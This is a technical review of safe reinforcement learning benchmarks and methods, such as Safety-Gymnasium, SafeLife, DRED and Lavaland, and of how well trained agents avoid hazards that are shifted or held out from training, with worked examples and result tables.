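The symbol $\propto$ means that these weights must still be divided by their total. With a positive $\alpha$, obstacles and goals cluster around the centre in training and towards the edge in the test.

A five-by-five grid is small enough to work through. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value in the experiments, a corner cell lies 2.83 steps from the centre in a straight line, so its training weight is $e^{-1.41}=0.243$. The weights of all 25 cells add up to 10.46, which gives the corner a probability of 2.3%. In the test its weight is 4.11 out of a total of 67.5, or 6.1%. The other cells work the same way:

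| Cells | Distance from centre | Probability per cell in training | Probability per cell in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 2.24 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 4 corners | 2.83 | 2.3% | 6.1% |

These figures are for placing a single obstacle and ignore the complication that the agent starts at the centre.

The contrast is sharper on the benchmark's own nine-by-nine grid, where each obstacle has a 0.33% chance of landing in a given corner in training and a 3.1% chance in the test. But each level has 25 obstacles, so if the generator draws their positions independently, about 8% of training levels have one in that corner. On these numbers, the test makes rare obstacle positions common but introduces no new ones.

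The researchers prove that the training and test distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ they still overlap a good deal. The total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, is about 0.49 for the position of one obstacle on the nine-by-nine grid. However, the main text defines $d$ as straight-line distance, while the proof squares it. With squared distances, a training obstacle would almost never land in a corner, and the test would be much stricter.

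In either case, the agent finds the obstacles only by stepping on them. Its network weights stay fixed, but it receives a record of its earlier steps, rewards and costs, which it can use in later episodes. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an agent stops hitting hidden obstacles, rather than whether it recognises a visible hazard in an unfamiliar place.

The researchers' own method, SCARED, trains an agent across many levels and penalises cost only in episodes that exceed a budget set by the user. In the gridworld and in four simulated robot tasks, the agent's reward rose and its cost fell from one test episode to the next. The agent also took more risks when the user set a larger budget. Another method, which imitates the learning histories of other safe agents, did fairly well in the gridworld. In the shifted navigation tasks with simulated robots, its reward improved but its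 cost did not fall.

In at least one comparison, the rival method had more trouble with unseen running speeds than with shifted obstacles, although the researchers expected the speeds, their in-distribution task, to be easier. The method adapted in the shifted gridworld, but with a four-legged robot called Ant at unseen speeds, its cost rose and its reward fell over successive episodes. The robot's complexity apparently mattered more than whether the test was in distribution.

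### A shield that learns from the same levels

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield to SCARED. Four networks predict how much more cost an action will lead to before the episode ends, and the shield uses the highest of the four predictions. It compares this prediction, $\hat Q(a)$, with the part of the budget that remains, $B$. In simplified form, each action gets the weight

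$$w(a)=\pi(a)\,e^{-\max(0,\;\hat Q(a)-B)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that SCARED would have given it. If 3 units of budget remain and an action's predicted cost is 5, its weight falls to $e^{-2}$, or about 14% of what it was. Actions within the budget keep their full weight, and the shield then rescales the weights into probabilities.

The shield makes risky actions less likely but never forbids them, and Kwon and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety over a whole run. Jin and colleagues, who tested a predictive shield on moved obstacles, assumed that its safety check was correct. By contrast, the predictions of Kwon and colleagues' shield come from the same training levels as the policy, so a shift in the levels can cause errors in both.

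The results below compare the shielded agent with SCARED alone, and each is averaged over a range of budgets. Point and Car are simulated robots that navigate among hidden obstacles, while Ant and HalfCheetah must run at unseen target speeds.

| Task | Test | Change in total reward | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Shifted obstacles and goals | +54% | −44% |
| Point | Shifted obstacles and goals | +36% | −2% |
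| Car | Shifted obstacles and goals | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | Unseen speeds | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | Unseen speeds | −39% | −81% |

The shield was clearly too cautious in HalfCheetah. It cut cost sharply, but the robot did much less of its task. Kwon and colleagues point out that the shield's model of the environment made its largest prediction errors in HalfCheetah, which may have made the shield too pessimistic.

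In a separate comparison on Point and Car, the shielded agents at first had higher costs than SCARED alone. From the third episode on for Point and the second for Car, their costs were lower, by 25% and 20% respectively. The early collisions probably explain why the overall cost reductions in the table are so small. A shield that improves only later is of limited use where even the first collision would be unacceptable.

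The shielded agent mostly kept within its budget except when the budget was close to zero, because then even a small error in the predicted cost was enough to cause a violation. This is a problem because a user who wants no collisions would set such a budget.

### Harm to the surroundings

In all these tests, the hazard is something the agent encounters. SafeLife, a suite of generated levels by Wainwright and Eckersley, instead measures side effects, the unintended damage an agent does to its surroundings. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three live neighbours.

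Under these rules, the effects of a small action can spread. A square block of four live cells is stable because each has three live neighbours. If an agent adds a fifth live cell directly against one side of the block, two of the original four die of crowding at the next step, and the pattern keeps changing. SafeLife therefore keeps the simulation running after the episode ends and averages the state of the world over those later steps.

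The agent may have to remove unwanted cells (pruning) or create cells in marked places (appending). Some levels change only when the agent acts, and others also change on their own. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) asked whether an agent could learn to avoid side effects in one of these settings and then help with another.

They trained two agents. The safe agent learned only to avoid side effects, and the task agent learned to prune or append. During training, the task agent incurred a penalty in proportion to the difference between its action probabilities and those of the safe agent:

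$$\text{loss}=\text{task loss}+\beta\,D(\pi_{\text{task}},\pi_{\text{safe}}).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets how much influence the safe agent has. In the transfer experiments, the researchers reused a safe agent from an earlier run without training it further. For instance, a safe agent from still levels with a pruning task guided a new task agent on changing levels with an appending task.

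On 100 levels outside the training set, task agents with a transferred safe agent generally did about as well as those whose safe agent had trained alongside them. The exception was appending on changing levels, where agents whose safe agent had trained alongside them finished faster. The usual alternative is to subtract a side-effect penalty from the reward. When pruning on changing levels, the agent trained this way caused little damage because it did very little, and it did not solve the task.

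"Zero-shot" describes only the safe agent here. The task agent still trained on the new task, so the experiment does not show how an already trained agent would behave on that task without further training. Miret and colleagues also chose which version of each task agent to report by picking the one with the shortest episodes on the 100 test levels. This tends to make results look better than they would on levels not used to make the choice.

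### When the choice of training levels creates the shift

So far the tester has decided how the test levels differ from the training levels. A training method that chooses which levels the agent practises on can also create a difference. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens.

Researchers select training levels because agents tend to learn a separate behaviour for each one. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. From the networks' internal activity alone, a simple classifier could identify the current level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. An agent that recognises its level can ignore the features that all the levels share and rely on a memorised route, which is no help on a new level.

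They connect this to a bound from earlier work on the generalisation gap, the average reward on training levels minus the average on unseen levels from the same distribution:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ limits how widely the returns can vary, and $I(L;\pi)$ measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. The bound is tighter when there are more training levels and when the agent's behaviour depends less on the level. It applies to reward, not harm, and does not cover test levels from a shifted generator.

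One popular method, prioritised level replay, tracks how badly the agent predicts its future reward on each level and replays the levels with large errors more often. It avoids levels the agent has begun to memorise, and in Procgen it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%. But the agent then trains on a different mix of levels from the one the generator produces.

Garcin and colleagues measure the resulting loss with what they call the shift-induced gap. This is the agent's average reward when training levels are weighted by how often the method selects them, minus its average when they are weighted equally. Suppose the method draws from two of ten training levels 80% of the time, and the agent scores 0.9 on those two and 0.4 on the other eight. Its average is 0.8 when weighted by selection and 0.5 when weighted equally, so the shift-induced gap is 0.3.

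In the Procgen game Miner, this gap accounted for almost all of the method's disadvantage on the training levels. Adding levels narrowed the generalisation gap only because scores on the training levels fell, while test scores did not improve.

New seeds for the original generator do not guarantee that a hazard test matches the training distribution. If the training method favours open levels, the agent will rarely train on levels crowded with lava, however often the generator makes them. The tester may then conclude that the agent failed on familiar levels when it had hardly practised on them.

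Methods that also create new levels can drift further from the intended task. Garcin and colleagues built a MiniGrid task in which green moss tends to be near the goal and lava tends to be far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it should follow the moss and avoid areas with a lot of lava. A generator that places tiles at random removes this pattern, so training on its levels does not teach the agent to use it.

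DRED trains a generative model on 512 original levels and uses it to produce similar ones. The agent trains mostly on the original levels at first, and the share of generated levels grows later. On 2,048 unseen levels from the original distribution, the agent earned 1.2 times the reward of the next-best method. On levels with nine times the area, it solved three times as many as the next-best method. These scores do not measure how often the agents entered lava.

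The order of practice also mattered. Two further versions started with the same 512 original levels and created new ones by making small edits to existing levels. One kept the original levels prominent early in training, while the other let edited levels compete with them from the start. The version that kept the original levels prominent did significantly better.

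## Safety-Gymnasium and related suites: what their test splits hold out

Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, replace lava grids with continuous spaces where simulated robots face several kinds of danger. Neither suite has an official test that holds out a hazard. Researchers normally score an agent in the environment it trained in, with new layouts from the same generator.

Such a test would be easy to set up in both suites, and Ray and colleagues point out that their ready-made environments offer many natural ways to divide training from testing. Several research groups have used these suites, or similar ones, to study transfer, but most of their experiments don't test the trained policy on an unfamiliar hazard without further learning.

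### Robots, tasks and levels

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a marked place, press the highlighted one of several buttons, and push a box to a marked place. After each success, the environment sets a new target and leaves the other objects where they are.

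The suite has danger zones, which it calls "hazards", as well as vases, pillars, gremlins and, in the button task, wrong buttons. The environment reports a separate cost for each kind and a combined cost, so a researcher can tell whether a robot entered danger zones or broke vases.

Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. The levels can also differ in which objects carry a penalty. In the pushing task, for example, only danger zones carry one at level 1, while pillars do too at level 2.

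Ji and colleagues kept this design in Safety-Gymnasium and added two more robots, tasks with several robots, tasks with a speed limit, and versions in which the robot sees through a camera. They compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments, but they too trained and scored agents in the same environments.

Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer problems for future work. One would measure how quickly an agent adapts when the safety requirements change but the task stays the same. The other would measure whether an agent forgets its caution as it learns a new task under the same safety requirements. Both let the agent keep learning after the change, so neither is a zero-shot test. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the suite, lists transfer and distributional shift among three priorities for further research.

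### A separate sensor for each kind of object

The robot perceives objects through simulated lidar, which gives it 16 readings in different directions for each kind of object. A reading is 0 when no object of that kind is in range and rises towards 1 as one gets close. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation page for the task of reaching a marked place, lists 48 readings for levels 1 and 2: 16 for the goal, 16 for danger zones and 16 for vases. Because each kind has its own readings, the robot never has to work out what an object is.

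This makes it awkward to hold out a kind of hazard, because a robot that trains without vases never learns to use its vase sensor. Let $v$ be the 16 vase readings and $o$ all the other inputs. The first layer of the network computes

$$h=\tanh(W_o\,o+W_v\,v+b),$$

where $W_o$ and $W_v$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. Without vases in training, $W_v$ keeps its random initial values. In the networks that Ji and colleagues used for the simpler robots, the first layer has 64 units, which leaves $64\times16=1{,}024$ untrained weights.

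When a vase first comes into range during the test, these weights add an arbitrary amount to every unit in the layer. The robot might swerve away from the vase, turn towards it or carry on as before. Across training runs with different initial weights, we have no reason to expect the robot to avoid the vase on average. The test would mostly measure how well the policy copes with random interference.

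In the original Safety Gym, the robot detects the goal and the correct button with the same lidar. Grbic and Risi (2021) note in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* that a policy trained to reach goals would therefore transfer perfectly to buttons, so they gave goals and buttons separate sensors to make the transfer harder.

The same choice would determine the result of a test with vases. If vases appeared on the danger-zone lidar, a policy that avoids danger zones would steer around vases too, without having learned anything about them. Camera images avoid the problem of unused inputs, because a new object appears in pixels that the network already processes. The policy might still respond badly to an unfamiliar shape or colour, but its response would depend on what it had learned.

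### From level 1 to level 2

Ray and colleagues suggest the first two levels with hazards as a ready-made pair for studying changed safety requirements. A researcher could also use them for a zero-shot test, by training a robot on level 1 of the goal task and putting it straight into level 2. Both levels have the same inputs, so the policy would run unmodified. The documentation gives the counts and dimensions, from which the densities follow:

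| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zones | 8 | 10 |
| Vases | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of hitting a vase | None | Yes |
| Area in which objects appear | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
| Danger zones per unit of area | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Vases per unit of area | 0.11 | 0.63 |

The biggest problem is that level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium, like that of the original suite, includes a vase the robot can hit without incurring a cost. A robot trained on level 1 that drives into vases on level 2 is applying what it learned, so for vases the test holds out only the rule that hitting them incurs a cost.

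Danger zones are a fairer test, since they cost the same on both levels. There are more of them on level 2, but they are more thinly spread because the area is larger. *BarrierFormer*, a study of a safety controller for robots, suggests why this matters. *BarrierFormer* (2026) varied density and workspace size separately in zero-shot tests, with density defined as

$$\rho=M/l^{\,n},$$

where $M$ is the number of obstacles, $l$ is the side of the workspace and $n$ is its number of dimensions. Safety generally fell as density rose. At a fixed density, performance generally fell as the workspace grew, possibly because longer routes brought the robot near more obstacles. For danger zones in the goal task, the two effects would pull in opposite directions.

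The larger area also makes the task harder, because the goal is more often beyond the lidar's range of 3 units. If the robot and the goal start at independent random points, the goal is out of range about 2.5% of the time on level 1 and 20% on level 2. A robot that can't detect its goal may wander into more hazards.

Level 2 is difficult even for agents that train on it. The table gives Ji and colleagues' results for the Car robot, with separate agents trained on each level under a cost limit of 25. PPO ignores cost, the two Lagrangian methods add an adjustable penalty for it, and CPO is designed to keep it within the limit at every update.

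| Algorithm | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.6 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 215.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.5 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 47.2 |
| CPO | 26.2 | 40.7 | 3.6 | 32.6 |

The three safe methods earned less than 14% as much reward on level 2 as on level 1, and two of them still broke the cost limit. The third, PPO-Lagrangian, kept to the limit but hardly did the task. If a robot trained on level 1 did badly on level 2, the cause might therefore be the level's difficulty or a failure to generalise. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare that robot with one trained on level 2.

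A better test would attach a cost to the vase in level 1, keep the area the same and change only the number of vases. The suite's environment-builder allows all of this. Reporting the costs from vases and danger zones separately would also help, because their sum could hide a fall in one and a rise in the other.

### New tasks among familiar danger zones

Grbic and Risi studied the second of Ray and colleagues' transfer problems, in which the task changes. Their agent has two networks. A policy network learns the task, while an "instinct" network watches for danger and can override it. If the policy proposes action $a^P$ and the instinct proposes $a^I$, the robot carries out

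$$a=m\,a^P+(1-m)\,a^I,$$

where the instinct network also chooses $m$, a number between 0 and 1. At $m=1$ the policy is in full control, and at $m=0$ the instinct is.

They first trained a policy to reach goals in a room without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 danger zones in a grid and trained the instinct. The frozen policy drove straight toward its goals, which gave the instinct many collisions to learn from. The instinct received more reward when it left the policy in control, which discouraged needless interventions.

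Next, they gave the trained instinct to an untrained policy that had to learn to press buttons among eight randomly placed danger zones. Over about 65 million training steps, the median run had 608 collisions, or roughly one in every 100,000 steps. An untrained policy without an instinct had far more collisions. A policy that had already learned to avoid danger zones while reaching goals did better than that, but still had far more collisions than the policy with the instinct. In a box-pushing task with 20 danger zones in a grid, the instinct again prevented most collisions. The robot with the instinct moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward in the button task.

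Only the number and arrangement of the danger zones changed. Grbic and Risi assume that the same states are unsafe in every task and that hazards look the same to the robot's sensors. The collision counts come from when the new policy was still learning, so they are evidence about safe exploration. They show that avoidance learned in one task can protect a robot learning another, but if a vase appeared, an instinct trained on danger zones would have untrained inputs for it, as any other network would.

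A safety critic, a similar idea, is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to harm. Grbic and Risi describe an earlier design by Srinivasan and colleagues in which the critic learns from the behaviour of a random policy, and the agent never takes actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Like the instinct, such a critic can carry over to a new task because a danger zone is equally dangerous whatever the robot is trying to do.

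A critic trained on random behaviour could block safe actions in the new task, even though the hazard is familiar, because the risk of an action depends partly on what the agent does next. Driving towards a danger zone is risky for an agent that moves at random but may be harmless for one that will turn in time.

### A cost function for unfamiliar obstacles

Safe RL algorithms often still violate constraints in Safety Gym even when the cost limit is zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried to remove these violations by adding a second, learned cost to the original one. A network with 41 parameters computes the added cost from the robot's lidar readings.

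They found the network by an evolutionary search, which started with 50 random networks and trained two agents with each, one using CPO and the other PPO-Lagrangian. The search kept the 10% of networks whose agents caused the fewest violations of the original cost, made altered copies of them and repeated the process. The winning network penalized the robot for being next to a danger zone as well as inside it, which in effect put a safety margin around the zone.

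He et al. ran the search using only the Point robot, the goal task and danger zones, then tested the resulting network in environments with pillars and with the box-pushing task. Agents using the extra cost reached zero violations in all of these environments, while agents with only the original cost did not. The network also worked with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, it worked for PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO failed to learn the task with or without it.

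The cost network had not been trained on these environments, which He and colleagues call unseen, but the agents trained in each of them. The original cost still applied during that training, so the agents could hit pillars and learn from it, and no policy was tested on a hazard it had not trained on.

The experiment also needed human help with the sensors. Environments with pillars have a pillar lidar but no danger-zone lidar, so the researchers fed the pillar readings into the network in place of the danger-zone readings. This works because it helps to keep a distance from either object, but it means a person had already identified the pillar as dangerous.

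He and colleagues also trained agents on the learned cost alone. These agents had fewer violations than agents that used only the original cost, but not zero. They suggest that some violations remained because the search always evaluated the two costs together. In an environment where nobody had specified the cost of a new obstacle, an agent would have to rely on the learned cost alone.

### Levels with new hazards

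Some suites add new kinds of hazard or change how hazards behave, so they are promising sources of held-out tests. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and "ghosts", which are danger zones that slowly move towards the robot. The penalty for touching a ghost is the same as for entering an ordinary danger zone, so replacing eight danger zones with eight ghosts changes only the hazard's behaviour.

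Zhao and colleagues made this comparison, but they trained separate agents for each condition. Ghosts significantly increased the cost for TRPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. Most of the safe algorithms appeared to become safer, and the researchers conclude that these algorithms are resilient to harder hazards.

That conclusion depends on how Zhao and colleagues measured safety. They divided each algorithm's cost by TRPO's cost in the same environment. Suppose ghosts raised TRPO's cost from 50 to 200 and a safe algorithm's cost from 10 to 20. The ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the safe algorithm did twice as much harm. Testing on held-out behaviour would mean training agents on stationary danger zones, evaluating them on ghosts and reporting the actual costs.

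*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom, each with three levels. The agent sees first-person images. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and carries them back to its starting area without overloading itself. Level 3 introduces acid pits, as well as decoy items that add weight but earn nothing. In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms above lava. The platforms stay still on level 1, change their layout at intervals on level 2 and also sway on level 3.

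In the main experiments, agents again trained on the level where they were scored. In Collateral Damage, for example, the agent fires rockets at moving enemies while trying to spare neutral characters. PPOPID, the most reliable method tested, earned rewards of 43.3, 27.2 and 14.5 on the three levels, with a cost of about 5 on each. PPOPID adjusts its penalty during training to bring the cost to the budget, so a steady cost is expected when it trains on each level, and doesn't show that safe behaviour carries over from one level to the next.

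In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues did move an agent between levels, training it for 100 million steps on each level in turn, and compared it with one that spent all 300 million steps on level 3. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones, gradual training raised the final reward from 6.7 to 18.8 and the cost from 3.9 to 4.9. In Collateral Damage, it raised the reward from 11.5 to 15.3 and barely changed the cost.

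The gradually trained agent had already trained for 100 million steps on level 3 before this measurement, so the result shows that easier levels help an agent learn harder ones. The researchers did not use Armament Burden in this experiment. They could test an agent on a new kind of hazard by stopping its training after level 2 and placing it among the acid pits, but they would need to remove the decoys first.

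### Recent robot tests on unseen obstacles

Two studies from 2026 did test trained robot policies on obstacles or arrangements that were absent from training. *SafeDojo* trained models to control robot arms from written instructions, such as to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, using demonstrations from the first level of the SafeLIBERO suite. It then tested them on the second level, where obstacles stood in unseen places along the arm's path, without collecting any further data there.

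This is a zero-shot test with a held-out place. *SafeDojo* also records two success rates, one for finishing the task and one for finishing it safely. A large gap between them means the arm often finishes the task but touches the obstacle on the way.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) comes closer to holding out a kind of obstacle. Its robot navigates with a pretrained model that the researchers improved through reinforcement learning. They tested it in ten scenes crowded with cylinders, cubes and other abstract shapes, with no household furniture. The model succeeded in 90.1% of 1,010 tasks, compared with 88.1% before reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as a sign that its obstacle avoidance does not depend on particular object categories.

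The pretrained model already handled the shapes well, and reinforcement learning added about 20 successes, a difference that could be chance if the tasks are independent. The obstacles were new in shape, but a cube blocks the robot's path just as a sofa does, so a policy that keeps clear of solid surfaces needs no new knowledge to avoid it. The result is good evidence that a navigation policy can avoid solid objects of unfamiliar shape, but not that it can avoid hazards that work differently, such as a wet floor.

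### The same danger in a different body

The diabetes experiment holds out a hazard's behaviour. Blood sugar is unsafe below 70 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre, but besides responding differently to insulin, patients absorb food and clear glucose at different speeds. The agent observes none of these differences. If $\theta$ stands for these hidden properties, the next state follows

$$s'\sim p(s'\mid s,a,\theta).$$

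The same dose can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another, even when their situations look identical. A policy trained on one patient encounters only one value of $\theta$, so training doesn't teach it to tell patients apart. Harm can also build up after the action that causes it, because successive insulin doses overlap. Kwon and colleagues argue that medicine is therefore a harder test than most robotics, where differences between environments are often visible. It is also unethical to let an agent learn about a new patient by trial and error.

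The repeated experiments covered three forms of diabetes and treatment, three age groups and eight algorithms, for a total of 72 settings. The safety generalisation gap appeared across diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithm.

To reduce the harm, they added a shield that adapts to each patient while leaving the policy unchanged. The shield contains several component models, each of which forecasts how blood sugar will change. It takes stretches of the patient's data for which the outcome is known and looks for the mixture of forecasts that fits them best:

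$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\lVert \tilde G w-\tilde y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tilde G$ contains the component forecasts, $\tilde y$ contains the changes that occurred, $w$ gives each component's weight, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on extreme weights. If a patient's blood sugar falls unusually far after insulin, components that predict large falls will tend to get more weight. The shield can therefore adapt to hidden differences without identifying their cause, as long as some mixture of its components resembles the patient. It also needs data from that patient, so the shielded system as a whole is not strictly zero-shot.

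What the shield does next depends on the patient's current blood sugar:

| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Action of the shield |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Gives fast-acting carbohydrate and blocks insulin |
| 60 to 80 | Leaves the policy in control |
| 80 or above | Forecasts the effects of the policy's likeliest recommendations and makes those that look unsafe less probable |

The researchers switched the forecasts off in the middle range because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. This leaves a weakness between 60 and 70, where the patient already has low blood sugar but a policy that has not adapted to that patient makes the decision alone. Above 80, the shield makes risky recommendations less likely but does not rule them out.

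Shielding increased time in the healthy range by 13–14% for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two of the stronger algorithms, and reduced clinical risk and swings in blood sugar. The shield may have recovered most or all of the time in range that policies lost on unseen patients, but the gain and the loss measure different things. A shield could also improve control of the training patient, so both scores would rise and the gap between them might remain. The emergency rule below 60 also contributes to the gain, and it would work equally well without forecasts.

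## Hazards of a kind the agent has never met

A robot that has learned to avoid sofas can also avoid a cube, because both block its path. Lava is harder to avoid for a robot that has only driven over dirt and grass, because lava doesn't block its path and the robot has never been harmed by any kind of ground.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces Lavaland, an early test of this case. In it, an engineer programs a robot to cross a grid to a target. She wants it to get there quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. But she expects only dirt and grass, so the reward she writes leaves lava out. The map she has in mind is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

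The robot in Lavaland already has a model of the grid and of its own movements, and it computes the route that scores best instead of learning by trial and error. It uses the "training" map only as evidence about what Alice had in mind. Lavaland therefore tests a way of interpreting a reward, and a good result does not show that a trained policy would avoid lava.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

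A robot that took Alice's reward literally would drive through lava whenever that was the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the reward as evidence of what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they have in mind. If so, a reward is poor evidence about anything those maps leave out.

A route $\xi$ scores $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the route's features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and $w$ gives the value of each feature. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, and the weights she writes down, the proxy reward, are $\tilde w$. With a training map $\tilde M$ in mind, she writes a given proxy with probability

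$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features the robot would collect on the training map if it followed that proxy, and $\beta$ sets how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the robot's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

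$P(w)$ is the robot's belief beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the exponential term over every proxy that Alice could have written.

No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is 0 whichever proxy Alice writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, Alice's reward does not change its belief about the lava weight.

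Suppose each dirt cell is worth −1 and the robot initially considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. On the training map, its route crosses nine dirt cells and scores −9 under all three values, so they remain equally likely. On the test map, it can take a short route across four dirt cells and two lava cells or a detour across nine dirt cells.

| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
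|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −9 |
| 0 | −4 | −9 |
| +10 | 16 | −9 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −9 |
| Worst of the three | −24 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Knowing that it is uncertain does not help unless it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a set $W$ of possible weights from the robot's belief and choose

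$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_{w\in W}w^\top\phi(s),$$

which scores each cell on the route by the least favourable weights in the set. They also tried using one least favourable set of weights for the whole route, but this worked much less well. They suspect that a single sample seldom contains a bad value for every terrain at once.

A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because rewards only measure how much better one thing is than another. Adding a constant to every feature leaves an ordinary planner's choice unchanged but can reverse a worst-case planner's. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average features from the training map worked best. With this reference point, the robot looks for routes that resemble its training routes, and it could usually find them because the training and test maps were so similar.

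### Lavaland's four conditions

The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and they varied what the robot could perceive:

| Condition | What the robot perceives | Why lava can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | Alice's reward ignores the lava indicator |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree on the training map | One sensor reads lava as grass, the other as target |
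| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, distributed differently for each terrain | Alice fits her reward to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, so lava gets an arbitrary value |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that knows dirt, grass and target | Lava gets the label of a familiar terrain |

In the first three conditions, the robot that combined the inference with worst-case planning avoided lava much better than one that took the reward literally. The condition with classifier features was much harder for both robots.

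Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the literal robot's trouble to the number of chances for error. If a map has 20 lava cells and each has a 5% chance of being mistaken for a target, 64% of maps contain at least one false target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already sorted. Its linear reward model could no longer easily both match Alice's intended behaviour and represent the uncertainty about lava.

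The side-effects condition is the easiest to interpret but the least realistic, because someone must have thought of lava to give the robot a lava indicator. A Safety Gym robot that encounters its first vase acts on untrained network weights, whereas the Lavaland robot treats the reward weight for lava as unknown.

The researchers admit that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the worked example, the robot would have the same information if the lava were gold, so it would take the same detour and lose 25 points. Lavaland's measure counts only lava entries, so it doesn't penalise this over-caution. The researchers suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

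The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation to the true one. The paper notes that if the robot perceived terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would penalise lava correctly and also score the other terrains as Alice wanted.

### Learning when to be careful

Alice's robot starts from a reward that a person wrote. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could learn from experience which actions are cautious, without anyone labelling them. Their agent observes rewards in a familiar environment and then has to act in a new one where it observes none.

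In the researchers' simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which they liken to asking for help, always earns 0.25. They then show the agent pictures of clothes or letters instead. An agent that relies on a single network's reward predictions asks for help on fewer than 2% of the clothes, because the network usually predicts a higher reward for naming some digit.

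The cautious agent uses 2,000 such networks, trained from different initial weights and with the examples in different orders. They agree that help earns 0.25 but disagree about the reward for calling a boot a 3. An algorithm called $k$-of-$N$ counterfactual regret minimisation then repeats three steps:

1. Draw $N$ of the networks at random.
2. Find the $k$ networks that predict the least reward for the current policy.
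3. Adjust the policy to earn more according to those $k$ networks.

With $k=N$, the agent uses only the average prediction. With $k=1$ and $N=20$, it acts on the worst of 20 predictions. For example, if four networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 for calling the boot a 3, the average of 0.425 is higher than the reward for asking for help, but the worst prediction of 0 is not.

The researchers optimised the policy in two ways, either over all the new pictures together or for one picture at a time. The most cautious agent, 1-of-20, asked for help at these rates:

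| Pictures | All together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |
| New examples of digits | Almost never | 2% |

The agent was more cautious with a single picture because the algorithm could search for the networks that made the lowest predictions for it. Over thousands of pictures, a network's low predictions for some offset its high predictions for others. Most of the letters on which the agent did not ask for help, such as o, s and z, look like digits.

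Another task removes the help action and makes caution less obvious. Naming digit $a$ earns $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong. An agent that guesses blindly among ten equally likely digits can expect

$$\frac{1}{10}(a+1)-\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{a+2}{9}=-\frac{1}{10}$$

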